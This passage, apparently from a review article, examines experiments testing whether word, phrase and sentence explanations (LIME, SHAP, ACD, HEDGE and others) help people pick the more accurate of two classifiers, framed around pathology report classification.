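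This flaw was unusually easy to reveal with single-word explanations. Each bad cue was a single word, and "Posting" has nothing to do with religion in any context, so nobody needed to read the surrounding sentence. The cues were also common enough to appear in six posts.

Another experiment in the same paper indicates how easily people recognised these words. Mechanical Turk workers saw ten posts, with ten of the flawed classifier's words marked in each, and crossed out those they thought it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and passed the result to new workers, starting with 10 people and ending with 250 classifiers after three rounds. This took a little under 11 minutes of work per classifier, and accuracy on the religious web pages improved. People largely agreed on which words did not belong. With submodular pick, they removed 200 words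 on average. At least half of the people removed 174 of these, and everyone removed 68.

A pathologist should be able to spot the same kind of flaw. If a classifier had learned that reports from one laboratory usually describe cancer, an explanation might highlight the laboratory's name, and she would see that this was a bad reason. She would have much more trouble spotting the flaw in a classifier that reacts to "negative" in "margins negative", because "negative" is a word that a good classifier should use.

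Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated model selection. They planted ten artificial words in product reviews. In the training and validation reviews, each planted word occurred in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the final test reviews it was equally common in both, so a classifier that relied on it would do worse there. The simulated user distrusted every planted word that appeared in the explanations, counted how many predictions depended on those words, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Averaged over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the right choice most often. This is good evidence that the explanations reveal unreliable words, but not that a person would recognise them, since the simulated user always did.

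### Reviews and abstracts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested two pairs of classifiers whose flaws were less obvious. All four were small neural networks that detect informative phrases of two to four words. One pair sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics.

The researchers made the worse review classifier by stopping its training after one pass through the data, instead of the eight used for the better one. They trained the worse abstract classifier on a single specialty from each field, such as quantum physics for physics, then tested it on the whole field. The better classifiers had macro-F1 scores of 0.90 on reviews and 0.94 on abstracts, and the worse ones 0.81 and 0.85. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, and a perfect classifier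 scores 1. The gap was 0.09 in both pairs, which is large for two products that a hospital might seriously consider.

Participants saw one text at a time, with the three words or phrases that counted most towards each classifier's prediction, and chose the more reasonable classifier. Confident answers scored 1 or −1, hesitant ones 0.5 or −0.5, and "no preference" 0. Each explanation method was tested on 100 texts per dataset, half of which both classifiers had labelled correctly and half of which both had labelled wrongly. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about reviews. One graduate or postgraduate in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering answered each question about abstracts.

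The two classifiers always agreed, so their predictions could not help anyone choose between them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not run a version with only predictions, but they included two sham explanations, which marked random words or random phrases. These are a better comparison because they control for the effect of seeing marked text.

Besides LIME, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the network's output back through its layers to the words. The phrase versions of both add up the scores of the words in a phrase, so they do not measure interactions between words. They also tested two methods they had devised for this type of network, both of which mark phrases that the network's phrase detectors have picked out. Grad-CAM-Text ranks these phrases by how strongly the prediction responds to them. The other method copies the last layers of the network as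 decision trees and lists the phrases that the trees use.

| Explanation | Reviews | Abstracts | Abstracts labelled correctly | Abstracts labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| LIME (words) | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP (words) | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
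| LRP (phrases) | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On reviews, no method did significantly better than marking words at random. Workers who answered the same question hardly agreed with one another: their agreement was about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the task of guessing the predicted class from the marked words, agreement was around 0.3, so the workers were not simply careless.

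On abstracts, all three single-word methods scored higher than random words, but this is weak evidence that they helped. Guessing should average 0, and random words scored −0.11, probably by bad luck. If people spread their answers evenly over the five options, the average of 100 answers would have a standard error of about 0.07. DeepLIFT, the best single-word method, scored only one standard error above 0.

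The most promising results are for phrases in abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, where LRP scored 0.24 and DeepLIFT 0.22. If everyone had been confident, 0.24 would mean that 62% of answers were right. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that these two methods can help people identify the poor model "to some extent". But these are the two highest of nine results, each from only 50 texts, and the advantage disappeared on abstracts that both classifiers had labelled wrongly. The researchers suggest this is probably because even a good classifier's evidence for a wrong answer tends to look unconvincing. A department without labelled reports would not know in advance which ones both classifiers had labelled correctly.

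Some participants also judged the classifiers by how the explanations looked. When two explanations seemed about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more marked text. This hurt the decision-tree method, which often marked fewer phrases for the better classifier. Some people also thought less of a classifier when its marked phrase crossed from one sentence into the next.

### Why LIME worked in one study and not in the other

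The most likely reason is the kind of flaw the worse network had. A network that stopped training too early may use much the same words as a fully trained one but weigh them less well. The three top words for each network could then all be reasonable, and people could not tell from them which network was worse.

Single words can also hide what a classifier does with a sentence. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reproduce an Amazon review in which a customer complains that the handles of some kitchen tongs "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". LIME marked "comfortably" as evidence for a positive review. The word looks like a good reason by itself, and only someone who reads the sentence will see that it is part of a complaint.

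The number of texts matters too, but it cannot account for the whole difference. Newsgroup participants based one choice on six posts, while the later participants made a choice for every text. Combining texts helps if each explanation is slightly informative. Someone who is right 60% of the time from one text would be right 68% of the time by going with the majority of six and tossing a coin for a tie. But LIME's scores of −0.02 and 0.03 suggest that its explanations told people almost nothing about which classifier was better, and combining six uninformative explanations would still leave them at 50%. Submodular pick might have found more revealing texts, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not test it.

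Our pathologists can therefore choose easily between A and B if the explanations show that one relies on something absurd. If the words marked for both are sensible, the pathologists have usefully ruled out an obvious flaw of this kind, but they have little basis for saying which classifier is more accurate.

### A very large gap in accuracy

Explanations might work better when one model is far worse than the other. In *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, Luss and Dhurandhar (2021) compared two networks that read handwritten digits, one 99.9% accurate and the other 60.2%. They chose digits partly because text samples are long and would have made the survey laborious. Anyone running such a test with pathology reports would face the same problem.

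They tested three kinds of explanation that highlight parts of the image. LIME marked the areas that counted towards the prediction. CEM-PP marked a minimal set of pixels sufficient to produce the same prediction. Their own method, PSEM, showed a series of such sets, each smaller than the one before, starting close to the full image. About 50 people with quantitative backgrounds received the survey and 37 replied. Each answered 30 questions, one for every combination of ten digits and three methods.

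In their survey, Luss and Dhurandhar asked people which model had made a particular prediction, although they describe the task as choosing the more accurate model. For example, they would show an image that resembled a 6, say that the two predictions were 6 and 5, and ask which model had predicted the 6. People answered correctly 58.9% of the time with PSEM, 43.5% with LIME and 41.1% with CEM-PP. PSEM's lead over both others was statistically significant.

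People could also answer "cannot tell", and they did so most often with LIME, so the 43.5% for LIME does not mean that they did worse than a coin toss. If they had answered "cannot tell" to 20% of the LIME questions, for example, they would have been right on about 54% of the rest. Still, somebody who has to choose a model and cannot tell which is more accurate can only guess.

This survey also had no version without explanations. Participants saw both predictions but not which model had made which, so without the highlighted pixels they could only have guessed, and been right half the time. A buyer would know which model made each prediction. Anyone can read a handwritten digit, and a model with 60.2% accuracy has less than a 1% chance of getting ten random digits right. If the survey had labelled each prediction with its model, nearly everyone would have found the better one after ten digits.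 With a gap this large, a short list of predictions is far more useful than any of the explanations, provided the person looking at it knows the right answers, as pathologists do for most reports.

People's preferences were also a poor guide to how accurately they answered with each method. Of all participants, 35.1% named CEM-PP as the most useful method for explaining the predictions. Those participants had answered 41.5% of the CEM-PP questions correctly and 60.0% of the PSEM questions.

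PSEM also works on text, but Luss and Dhurandhar compared text explanations only through automatic consistency checks and worked examples, without participants. In one example, a network with 64% accuracy labeled a medical post as Christianity. LIME explained the label with "woman", "needless", "marri" and "war" (the network used shortened word forms). PSEM kept "pregnant", "woman" and "young" along with several medical words, from which Luss and Dhurandhar guessed that the network had associated the post with debates about abortion. Nobody checked this guess, but a reader who saw only LIME's four words would have been unlikely to make it.

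In the 2025 image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the few people who saw only LIME explanations also did about as well as guessing. None of these experiments involved choosing between large language models. Their text classifiers were all small models trained for a single task, like those the Kentucky registry still uses.

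## Do explanations that show word combinations work better?

Explanations that show word combinations worked better in one small experiment. Singh and colleagues asked eleven students to choose the more accurate of two sentiment classifiers. The students beat chance with ACD, which scores phrases in a tree, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion. This is weak evidence that showing word combinations helps, because each method's score comes from only three questions and the worse classifier was a scrambled copy of the better one. Most other tests of phrase and sentence explanations gave people a different task.

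There are good reasons to expect combinations to help. A tree would distinguish the two invented classifiers that had the same Shapley values for "no evidence of carcinoma", because it also shows the score of "carcinoma" by itself. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, compare trees for two networks on a real film review, a favourable one containing the words "not a bad". The network that labelled the review correctly gave weight to "not a bad" as a unit. The other did not connect "not" with "bad", and "bad" pushed it towards the wrong label. The trees make it clear which network handled the negation better in this review, but an experiment is needed to find out whether people can also judge overall accuracy from a few such trees.

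### The ACD experiment

The eleven participants were graduate students at the researchers' university who had all taken a machine learning class. They compared networks for sentences from film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs. For each kind of data, Singh and colleagues took a standard network and made a weaker copy by shuffling some of its weights (25% for sentences and digits, 0.8% for photographs). They explained the predictions with ACD, contextual decomposition without the tree, integrated gradients and occlusion. Each student answered three questions for every combination of method and kind of data, making 36 comparisons in total.

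Each question showed both models' explanations for two examples and asked which model was more accurate. For sentences, blue marked positive words or phrases and red marked negative ones. The researchers chose examples on which the models disagreed most. Each model was right about one of the two, so the models tied on correct predictions.

| Data | Accuracy of the two models | Result |
|---|---|---|
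| Film-review sentences | 85.8% and 79.8% | Only ACD and contextual decomposition beat 50%. ACD did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not than contextual decomposition. |
| Digits | 97.7% and 79.6% | ACD did about as well as the other methods. |
| Photographs | 42.8% and 32.3% | Only ACD beat 50%, and its lead over the other methods was not significant (p between 0.07 and 0.15). |

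The students also ranked the four explanations of a prediction by how much each led them to trust the model. On a scale where 4 is best, ACD averaged 3.5 for photographs. For both sentences and photographs, it ranked significantly above every other method, including contextual decomposition (p below 0.005). For digits, it ranked significantly above occlusion only. With sentences, the students ranked ACD's tree above contextual decomposition even though it did not help them choose the more accurate model significantly more often.

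### How much 33 answers can show

Each score for a method on one kind of data is based on 33 answers, three from each student. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce at least 22 correct answers (67%) about 4% of the time, so a score below 67% could easily be luck. Singh and colleagues published the scores as bars in a chart and tested the methods against one another, but report no test of any score against the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were twelve scores, there would have been a nearly 40% chance of at least one reaching 67% even if every student had guessed every answer.

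All eleven students saw the same three pairs of examples, so their answers were not independent. If some irrelevant detail in each question, such as a dark patch of red in one picture, swayed every student the same way, a method could score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it would score at least 67% by luck half the time. Real students would not agree so completely, but the methods might well have ranked differently with another three pairs of sentences.

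The experiment also used the same pairs for all four methods, so the questions were equally hard for each. However, every student saw each pair four times and could carry over a judgement from one version to the next, which would have made the methods look more alike than they were.

The experiment had no condition without explanations. Students might not have scored 50% in such a condition, even though the models tied in correct predictions, because some mistakes are worse than others. If model A got an obviously glowing sentence wrong and model B got a subtle one wrong, most people would choose B. But with integrated gradients and occlusion, the students judged the same sentences and did no better than chance, so the sentences alone probably did not reveal the answer.

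Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) describe the experiment again in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. They repeat that ACD did substantially better than the other methods on photographs but leave out the p-values. They report no new participants, so the paper is not a replication.

### Did the tree help, or the scores?

Contextual decomposition also beat chance on sentences, so the tree may have added nothing. With 33 answers per method, two scores have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the experiment would probably have missed a 10-point advantage for ACD over contextual decomposition. Singh and colleagues concluded that the tree helped only with photographs, where the evidence was weak.

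It is also unclear what the students saw under contextual decomposition, which does not itself choose phrases to show. According to the survey's instructions for images, only some pictures had an extra row with groups of pixels. Contextual decomposition therefore probably appeared as scores for single parts of an image and, in the sentence questions, for single words. If so, the students beat chance with single-word scores, and the experiment provides no significant evidence that showing word combinations helped.

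Better single-word scores could explain the result, though the experiment did not test this. Contextual decomposition should give "unforgettable" a positive score in most film reviews when the network is good, but it would give some such words negative scores when the network is scrambled. A reader could easily spot "unforgettable" marked in red. With occlusion, a positive word can get a negative score even in a good network, as "carcinoma" did in the invented phrase, so an odd colour is weaker evidence of a fault.

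### A scrambled network and an undertrained one

Shuffling a classifier's weights probably distorts its scores for many words and phrases at once, including common ones. A classifier that a vendor trained poorly would more likely score common words sensibly and fail on rarer wording. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's undertrained review network is closer to that case, and none of their phrase explanations helped people recognise it.

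ACD might still have worked on the undertrained network. None of the phrase scores in that study showed interactions the way a tree can, and the participants and texts also differed. Finding out which difference mattered would require testing ACD on an undertrained network, or the other phrase methods on a scrambled one.

The students in the ACD experiment knew about machine learning, and judging a film review takes no special knowledge. Pathologists, by contrast, can tell whether a phrase is a good reason for a diagnosis, but most have never had to interpret a tree of coloured phrases.

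### Phrases that people prefer

In the other human tests of phrase and sentence explanations, nobody had to choose between models. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) reused the trust ranking from the ACD experiment to test newer methods. One of them, sampling and occlusion, hides a phrase repeatedly, each time among different neighbouring words generated by a language model. For "carcinoma" in "no evidence of carcinoma", it might average over "biopsy shows carcinoma", "suspicious for carcinoma" and similar phrases. The score then reflects the word's usual effect rather than its effect in one sentence.

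The classifier was BERT, an early transformer, and the texts were sentences from film reviews. People ranked the trees from sampling and occlusion significantly higher than ACD's (p < 0.05). The scores from sampling and occlusion also correlated more strongly with people's own ratings of the phrases (0.66, against 0.37 for ACD). Both results measure only which explanations people preferred and how plausible the explanations were.

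*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) also reports better agreement for phrases than for single words. The correlation with one annotator's ratings was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 for phrases. The researchers did not pursue the comparison because it was hard to decide which phrases should count as important.

Phrases may also do well just because they show more text. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to guess the predicted class of an abstract from three marked fragments, phrases picked at random scored 0.29 and single words picked by LRP scored 0.26. Three phrases can contain up to twelve words, so even a random selection may reveal the subject. A fair test has to show the same amount of text in both conditions.

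### Whole sentences

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) highlighted about a tenth of each text, either as separate words or as whole sentences. They scored the words and sentences with SHAP. To score sentences, the software removed whole sentences rather than individual words, which takes far less calculation. A report with twelve sentences has only 4,096 possible sets of them, so the software could try them all.

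Crowd workers then labelled either film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. The table shows the share of correct labels, based on 2,150 answers for reviews and 1,950 for articles.

| Highlighting | Film reviews | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting. They did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but neither difference met the study's significance threshold of 0.017 (p was 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for articles). Zafar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sentence explanations are significantly more effective. They also had medical abstracts, but left them out of the human study because crowd workers lacked the expertise.

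Another of their results is more relevant to choosing between two classifiers. They trained the same network twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, and treated the two resulting classifiers as functionally equivalent. For BERT on film reviews, the top-scoring quarter of the words was never the same for both classifiers, while the top-scoring quarter of the sentences was the same in 53% of reviews. Exact matches are easier with sentences because a review has so few sentences. Sentences also did better than words in a comparison of typical overlap on film reviews and medical abstracts, but words did better on Wikipedia articles.

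Classifiers A and B may mark different words in a pathology report only because their training started from different random numbers. Highlighting whole sentences would reduce this problem for some kinds of text, and would keep "no evidence of carcinoma" together. But if both classifiers highlight the sentence that contains the diagnosis, the pathologist learns little about how they differ.

### Phrases that explain a strange word

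A single-word explanation can also make a good classifier look bad. In Amazon reviews, the word "problems" is evidence that a review is positive, because customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tested whether showing people common phrases that contain such a word helps them make sense of it. Their 300 participants, in six groups of 50, said which sentiment each word indicated and whether a classifier should rely on it.

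Without help, people did no better than guessing. They named the sentiment correctly 50% of the time, and 25% of the time they were right about both the sentiment and whether the classifier should rely on the word. Phrases made people significantly better at naming the sentiment, but phrases alone did not significantly improve their judgment of whether the classifier should rely on the word. A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word did improve that judgment significantly. The best results came from combining the chart with phrases or with whole example reviews.

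Every word in the study was useful to the classifier, so the right answer to the second question was always yes. A tool that made people accept any word would have scored just as well. The study therefore did not test whether people would still have rejected a bad word, like "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment, after seeing it in typical phrases. The phrases came from the training reviews, and the classifiers used only single words, so the phrases explained why "problems" goes with positive reviews, not how a classifier combined words.

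### When the best model has the least convincing phrases

Chen and colleagues built their trees with a method called HEDGE. It starts with the whole text, splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, and keeps splitting until only single words remain. To test HEDGE, they showed nine Mechanical Turk workers 100 film reviews. With each review, the workers saw the highest-scoring word or phrase (up to five words long) from each of several methods, and guessed the label an LSTM had given the review.

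The guesses matched the LSTM's label 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD, which came second to last of eight methods. The gap between HEDGE and LIME could be chance, but ACD's deficit is probably real. LIME, a single-word method, clearly beat ACD here, though ACD had done best on sentences in the model selection experiment. The LSTM labelled 87% of reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the phrases and labelled every review correctly would also have matched it about 87% of the time.

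Chen and colleagues then used HEDGE to explain three different networks. The workers' guesses matched the LSTM's predictions 89% of the time, those of a network of phrase detectors 84% of the time, and BERT's 75% of the time. The networks ranked in the opposite order for accuracy on film reviews, with the LSTM at 87.0%, the network of phrase detectors at 90.1% and BERT at 93.0%.

The researchers see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. BERT also seems to have depended more on context. When they scattered the words of the top phrase through the rest of the text, BERT's confidence fell at least twice as much as the other networks' did. A five-word excerpt may leave out too much of what a network like BERT uses. Anyone who favoured the network whose phrases best supported its labels would have ranked these three in reverse order of accuracy, although the workers were not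 choosing between the networks.

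## Why do people pick the wrong model even when explanations are shown?

People who compare two models by their explanations tend to prefer the one whose marked words look like good reasons. They choose wrongly when the less accurate model's marked words look just as good, or when the more accurate model relies on words that seem absurd. People also learn little about a model from marked words. In one experiment, many of them missed the answer even though the researchers had built it into the explanation. None of these experiments used medical text.

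### Explanations that match people's beliefs

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The argument "No animals can fly and all cats are animals, so no cats can fly" is logically valid. It is still valid if "cats" is replaced with "birds", but people more often call the bird version invalid.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard suspected that people can pass model selection tests without thinking hard about the explanations if one model clearly departs from human intuition, as the flawed newsgroup classifier did. They therefore added a harder comparison.

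The researchers used three models that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well those words match the right answer. The best model scored 0.79 and the medium one about 0.2 less. The worst scored 0.17, because the researchers had trained it to find the last word of the question in the passage and return it. Mechanical Turk workers compared two of the models. They saw each passage with the most important words for each model highlighted, and chose the model they expected to perform better.

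| Models compared | Right choices with gradients | Right choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 89% | 95% |
| Best and medium | 85% | 52% |

Each percentage comes from about 360 answers by about 12 people. The two methods differed significantly only on the hard comparison (p < 0.001), where people shown integrated gradients scored close to chance.

After every choice, the workers described how the model they had judged worse would fail. Everyone had to do this, so the experiment cannot show whether the question made people choose more carefully, but their answers help to explain the 52% accuracy. In the easy comparison, 70–80% of the answers were generic, such as "model B is wrong". In the hard comparison, workers complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of the answers about integrated gradients, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.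 Since nearly half of the choices were wrong, many of these complaints were probably about the better model.

González and colleagues conclude that the task becomes much harder when both models roughly match human beliefs. This can't be the only reason, because people shown plain gradients chose correctly 85% of the time between the same two models. The researchers leave open whether integrated gradients is the more faithful method. If it is, the workers rated the better model lower because its explanation accurately reflected its reasoning, and an engineer might have made better use of that explanation.

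The experiment also had no group without highlighting. Highlighted words often included the model's answer, so a worker who had read the passage could check whether that answer was right. A pathologist comparing two classifiers already sees their labels, and would gain nothing from highlighting that only revealed the label.

A companion experiment gives more direct evidence of how strongly people rely on their own beliefs. Workers predicted a model's answers and saw its actual answer after each attempt. Without explanations, they matched the worst model's answer only 16% of the time, even after 15 practice questions. They gave the correct answer 48% of the time, although this model was nearly always wrong. With explanations, they matched the model's answer 69% of the time using gradients and 58% using integrated gradients. Explanations can therefore correct a false belief about a model, at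 least when the model follows a rule this simple.

A pathologist expects a cancer label to rest on words such as "carcinoma" and "invasive". Explanations for two properly trained classifiers will probably both highlight such words in most reports, so choosing between them would be more like comparing the best and medium models.

### Accurate classifiers that rely on odd words

Qu and colleagues trained a classifier for each of five product categories, using 200,000 Amazon reviews per category. All five treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review, yet had F1 scores of at least 0.90 on other reviews. The researchers kept a puzzling word only if removing it made the classifier significantly worse, so the words a reader might object to were helping to make the classifiers accurate.

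Some of the words make sense only to someone who knows how customers write. In reviews of car products, "fit" counts towards a negative review, because customers rarely mention fit unless a part doesn't fit. "Minutes" counts towards a positive review of a car product, because customers write that they installed it in minutes, but towards a negative review of a pet product, because they write that it broke within minutes. Someone who saw one classifier mark "minutes" as positive and another mark it as negative might well conclude that one of them was faulty.

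More information did not always help. People who could read up to 50 example reviews spent longer on each word but did not get significantly better at naming its sentiment. A pie chart of positive and negative reviews helped people name the sentiment but not describe how customers use the word, so they accepted the association without understanding it. Qu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews and participants made up reasons why those words mattered. An odd word could therefore lead people to reject a good classifier or make up a justification for a bad one.

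It's reasonable to infer that people in Qu and colleagues' study would have rated the accurate classifier lower, but none of them actually chose between two classifiers. The researchers also picked words they expected to be puzzling, so the results don't show how often a reader would come across such words.

A word can have a large score even when it is unrelated to the right label. Suppose one laboratory ends every report with "This test screens for carcinoma", whatever the diagnosis. A sensible classifier might add a point for each "carcinoma" and subtract a point for "screens", to cancel the "carcinoma" in the footer. "Screens" is equally common in reports with and without cancer, but the explanation would mark it as strong evidence against cancer. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients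 and several other methods all give importance to suppressor variables. The score for "screens" is faithful, since the classifier does use the word, but a pathologist would probably count that use as a fault.

### Learning little from marked words

A pathologist choosing a classifier from a handful of reports has to learn from them how each classifier will behave on the rest. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether marked words help people learn this. Its classifiers labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task that people get right only about 60% of the time and have few firm beliefs about. A linear classifier, which adds up one weight for each word, was 87.8% accurate, and a BERT classifier 89.8%.

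The 173 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, about 25 in each of seven groups. For each of 20 practice reviews, they guessed the classifier's label, then saw the real label, the classifier's confidence and, in five of the groups, an explanation. They then had three minutes to lower the confidence by editing the review without changing what it said about the stay. The confidence and the explanation updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews, they did the same with a test review, but without an explanation. The average worker made 7.5 edits per review and so saw how the classifier responded to about 225 texts.

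| Classifier and explanation | Labels guessed correctly | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test reviews whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
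| BERT, the same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, not even for the linear classifier, whose weights almost completely describe how it works. People had to guess before they saw the weights for each review, so they relied on weights they remembered from earlier ones, and few people can add up dozens of weights in their heads. Arora and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs, but not of one with eight.

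The workers paid attention to the explanations. They made between 32% and 49% of their edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, depending on the method and the type of edit. Workers shown LIME explanations made 49% of their replacements among these words, but did no better on test reviews than people who had never seen an explanation.

Some explanations did help with editing. The evidence for the linear classifier's weights is borderline, because the paper's text reports the extra fall in confidence as significant at p < 0.05 but its table marks it only at p < 0.1. The list of 40 words had a much clearer effect. Arora and colleagues made this list by training a linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 further reviews and taking the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. The linear model gave the same label as BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. People with the list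 changed BERT's label on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without any explanation.

The list described the classifier as a whole, while LIME and integrated gradients explained one prediction at a time. A department might learn more from a list of each classifier's most influential words than from a few marked-up reports. Arora and colleagues did not test this, because each worker worked with only one classifier. Pathologists would also know much better which words ought to matter than these workers did for fake reviews.

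### Explanations that contain the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people to compare two image models that were supposed to detect buses and trains, and gave them an ideal explanation designed to reveal which model was right. The researchers had trained the worse model on pictures in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses and trains.

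The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning. They studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. Twelve questions asked which model was more likely to be right about a particular picture, and three asked which model to deploy. One group saw no explanations. Each of the other six groups saw pictures highlighted by one method, which was either SmoothGrad or GradCAM, both standard methods, or the ideal "oracle" method. They saw the highlights either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions.

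When a model detected a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the picture had no vehicle. When a model detected neither, the oracle highlighted some other object. If both models gave the same answer, the highlighting was brighter for the more confident one. The difference between the two highlighted pictures always indicated the right choice. The researchers generated the highlighting from the models' answers, so it did not faithfully show what the models computed. They meant it as a rough upper limit on how much this kind of highlighting could help.

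| Highlighting | With the examples only | Throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without explanations were right 67.8% of the time, and no other group differed significantly from them. The group shown SmoothGrad throughout did worse and came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.010, where the threshold was 0.0083).

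Each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if every answer were independent, the oracle would have had to raise the score to about 85% for the improvement to be statistically significant. The oracle group also scored far below what the oracle made possible, which is more informative. Someone who had worked out the rules would get all twelve picture questions right and average 90% overall by guessing the other three. The group that had the oracle throughout averaged 75.6%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only about 85%.

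According to Im and colleagues, participants interpreted the oracle in very different ways. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned that the worse model reacted to cars, compared with one of the six who saw no explanations. With so few people, this difference could be chance. The predictions alone were quite informative. One participant without explanations worked out error rates from the examples, in which one model made 7 mistakes and the other made 15.

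An explanation may also add nothing to what people can see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found this for most of the explanations in an earlier experiment on labelling the sentiment of reviews, although people in that experiment were making decisions with a model's help, not choosing a model.

### What attributions can fail to reveal

Some of the difficulty comes from the explanations themselves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people using certain methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to changes in its input. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear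 if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

In an invented example, two programs estimate risk from tumour size alone, and both give 0 at the baseline size of zero. The first program's output rises steadily to 3 at 20 mm and keeps rising. The second program's output rises to 5 at 10 mm, falls back to 3 at 20 mm and keeps falling. For a 20 mm tumour, any complete method must give size a score of 3 in both programs. A slightly larger tumour would raise the first program's output and lower the second's, but nobody could tell this from the score.

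Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen at any input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both. Someone who uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that isn't. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

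The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, with a baseline that includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as reasonably large neural networks can. Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case values over the whole family, so the theorem shows that misleading models exist but not that training usually produces them.

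Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on trained networks, with five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

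These results apply to pathology reports only by analogy. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features that take more than a few distinct values, but a word has only two, present or absent. A related failure does occur with words, since two very different classifiers can have the same Shapley values for "no evidence of carcinoma". The theorems also concern how a model behaves near one input, and do not rule out that people could use attributions to choose the more accurate of two models. They do mean that a model may use a feature whose SHAP score is zero.

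Running the model on altered inputs is more reliable. If the output never changes faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ of the input will detect a change of at least ε with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and will never raise a false alarm. For one feature, with L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a probability of 92%. Ten features at once would take roughly 20,000 trials. To test a single word in a report, occlusion needs only one extra run of the classifier.

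*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. This supports scoring phrases as well as words, but the proof is about functions and does not show that people would pick the more accurate classifier more often.

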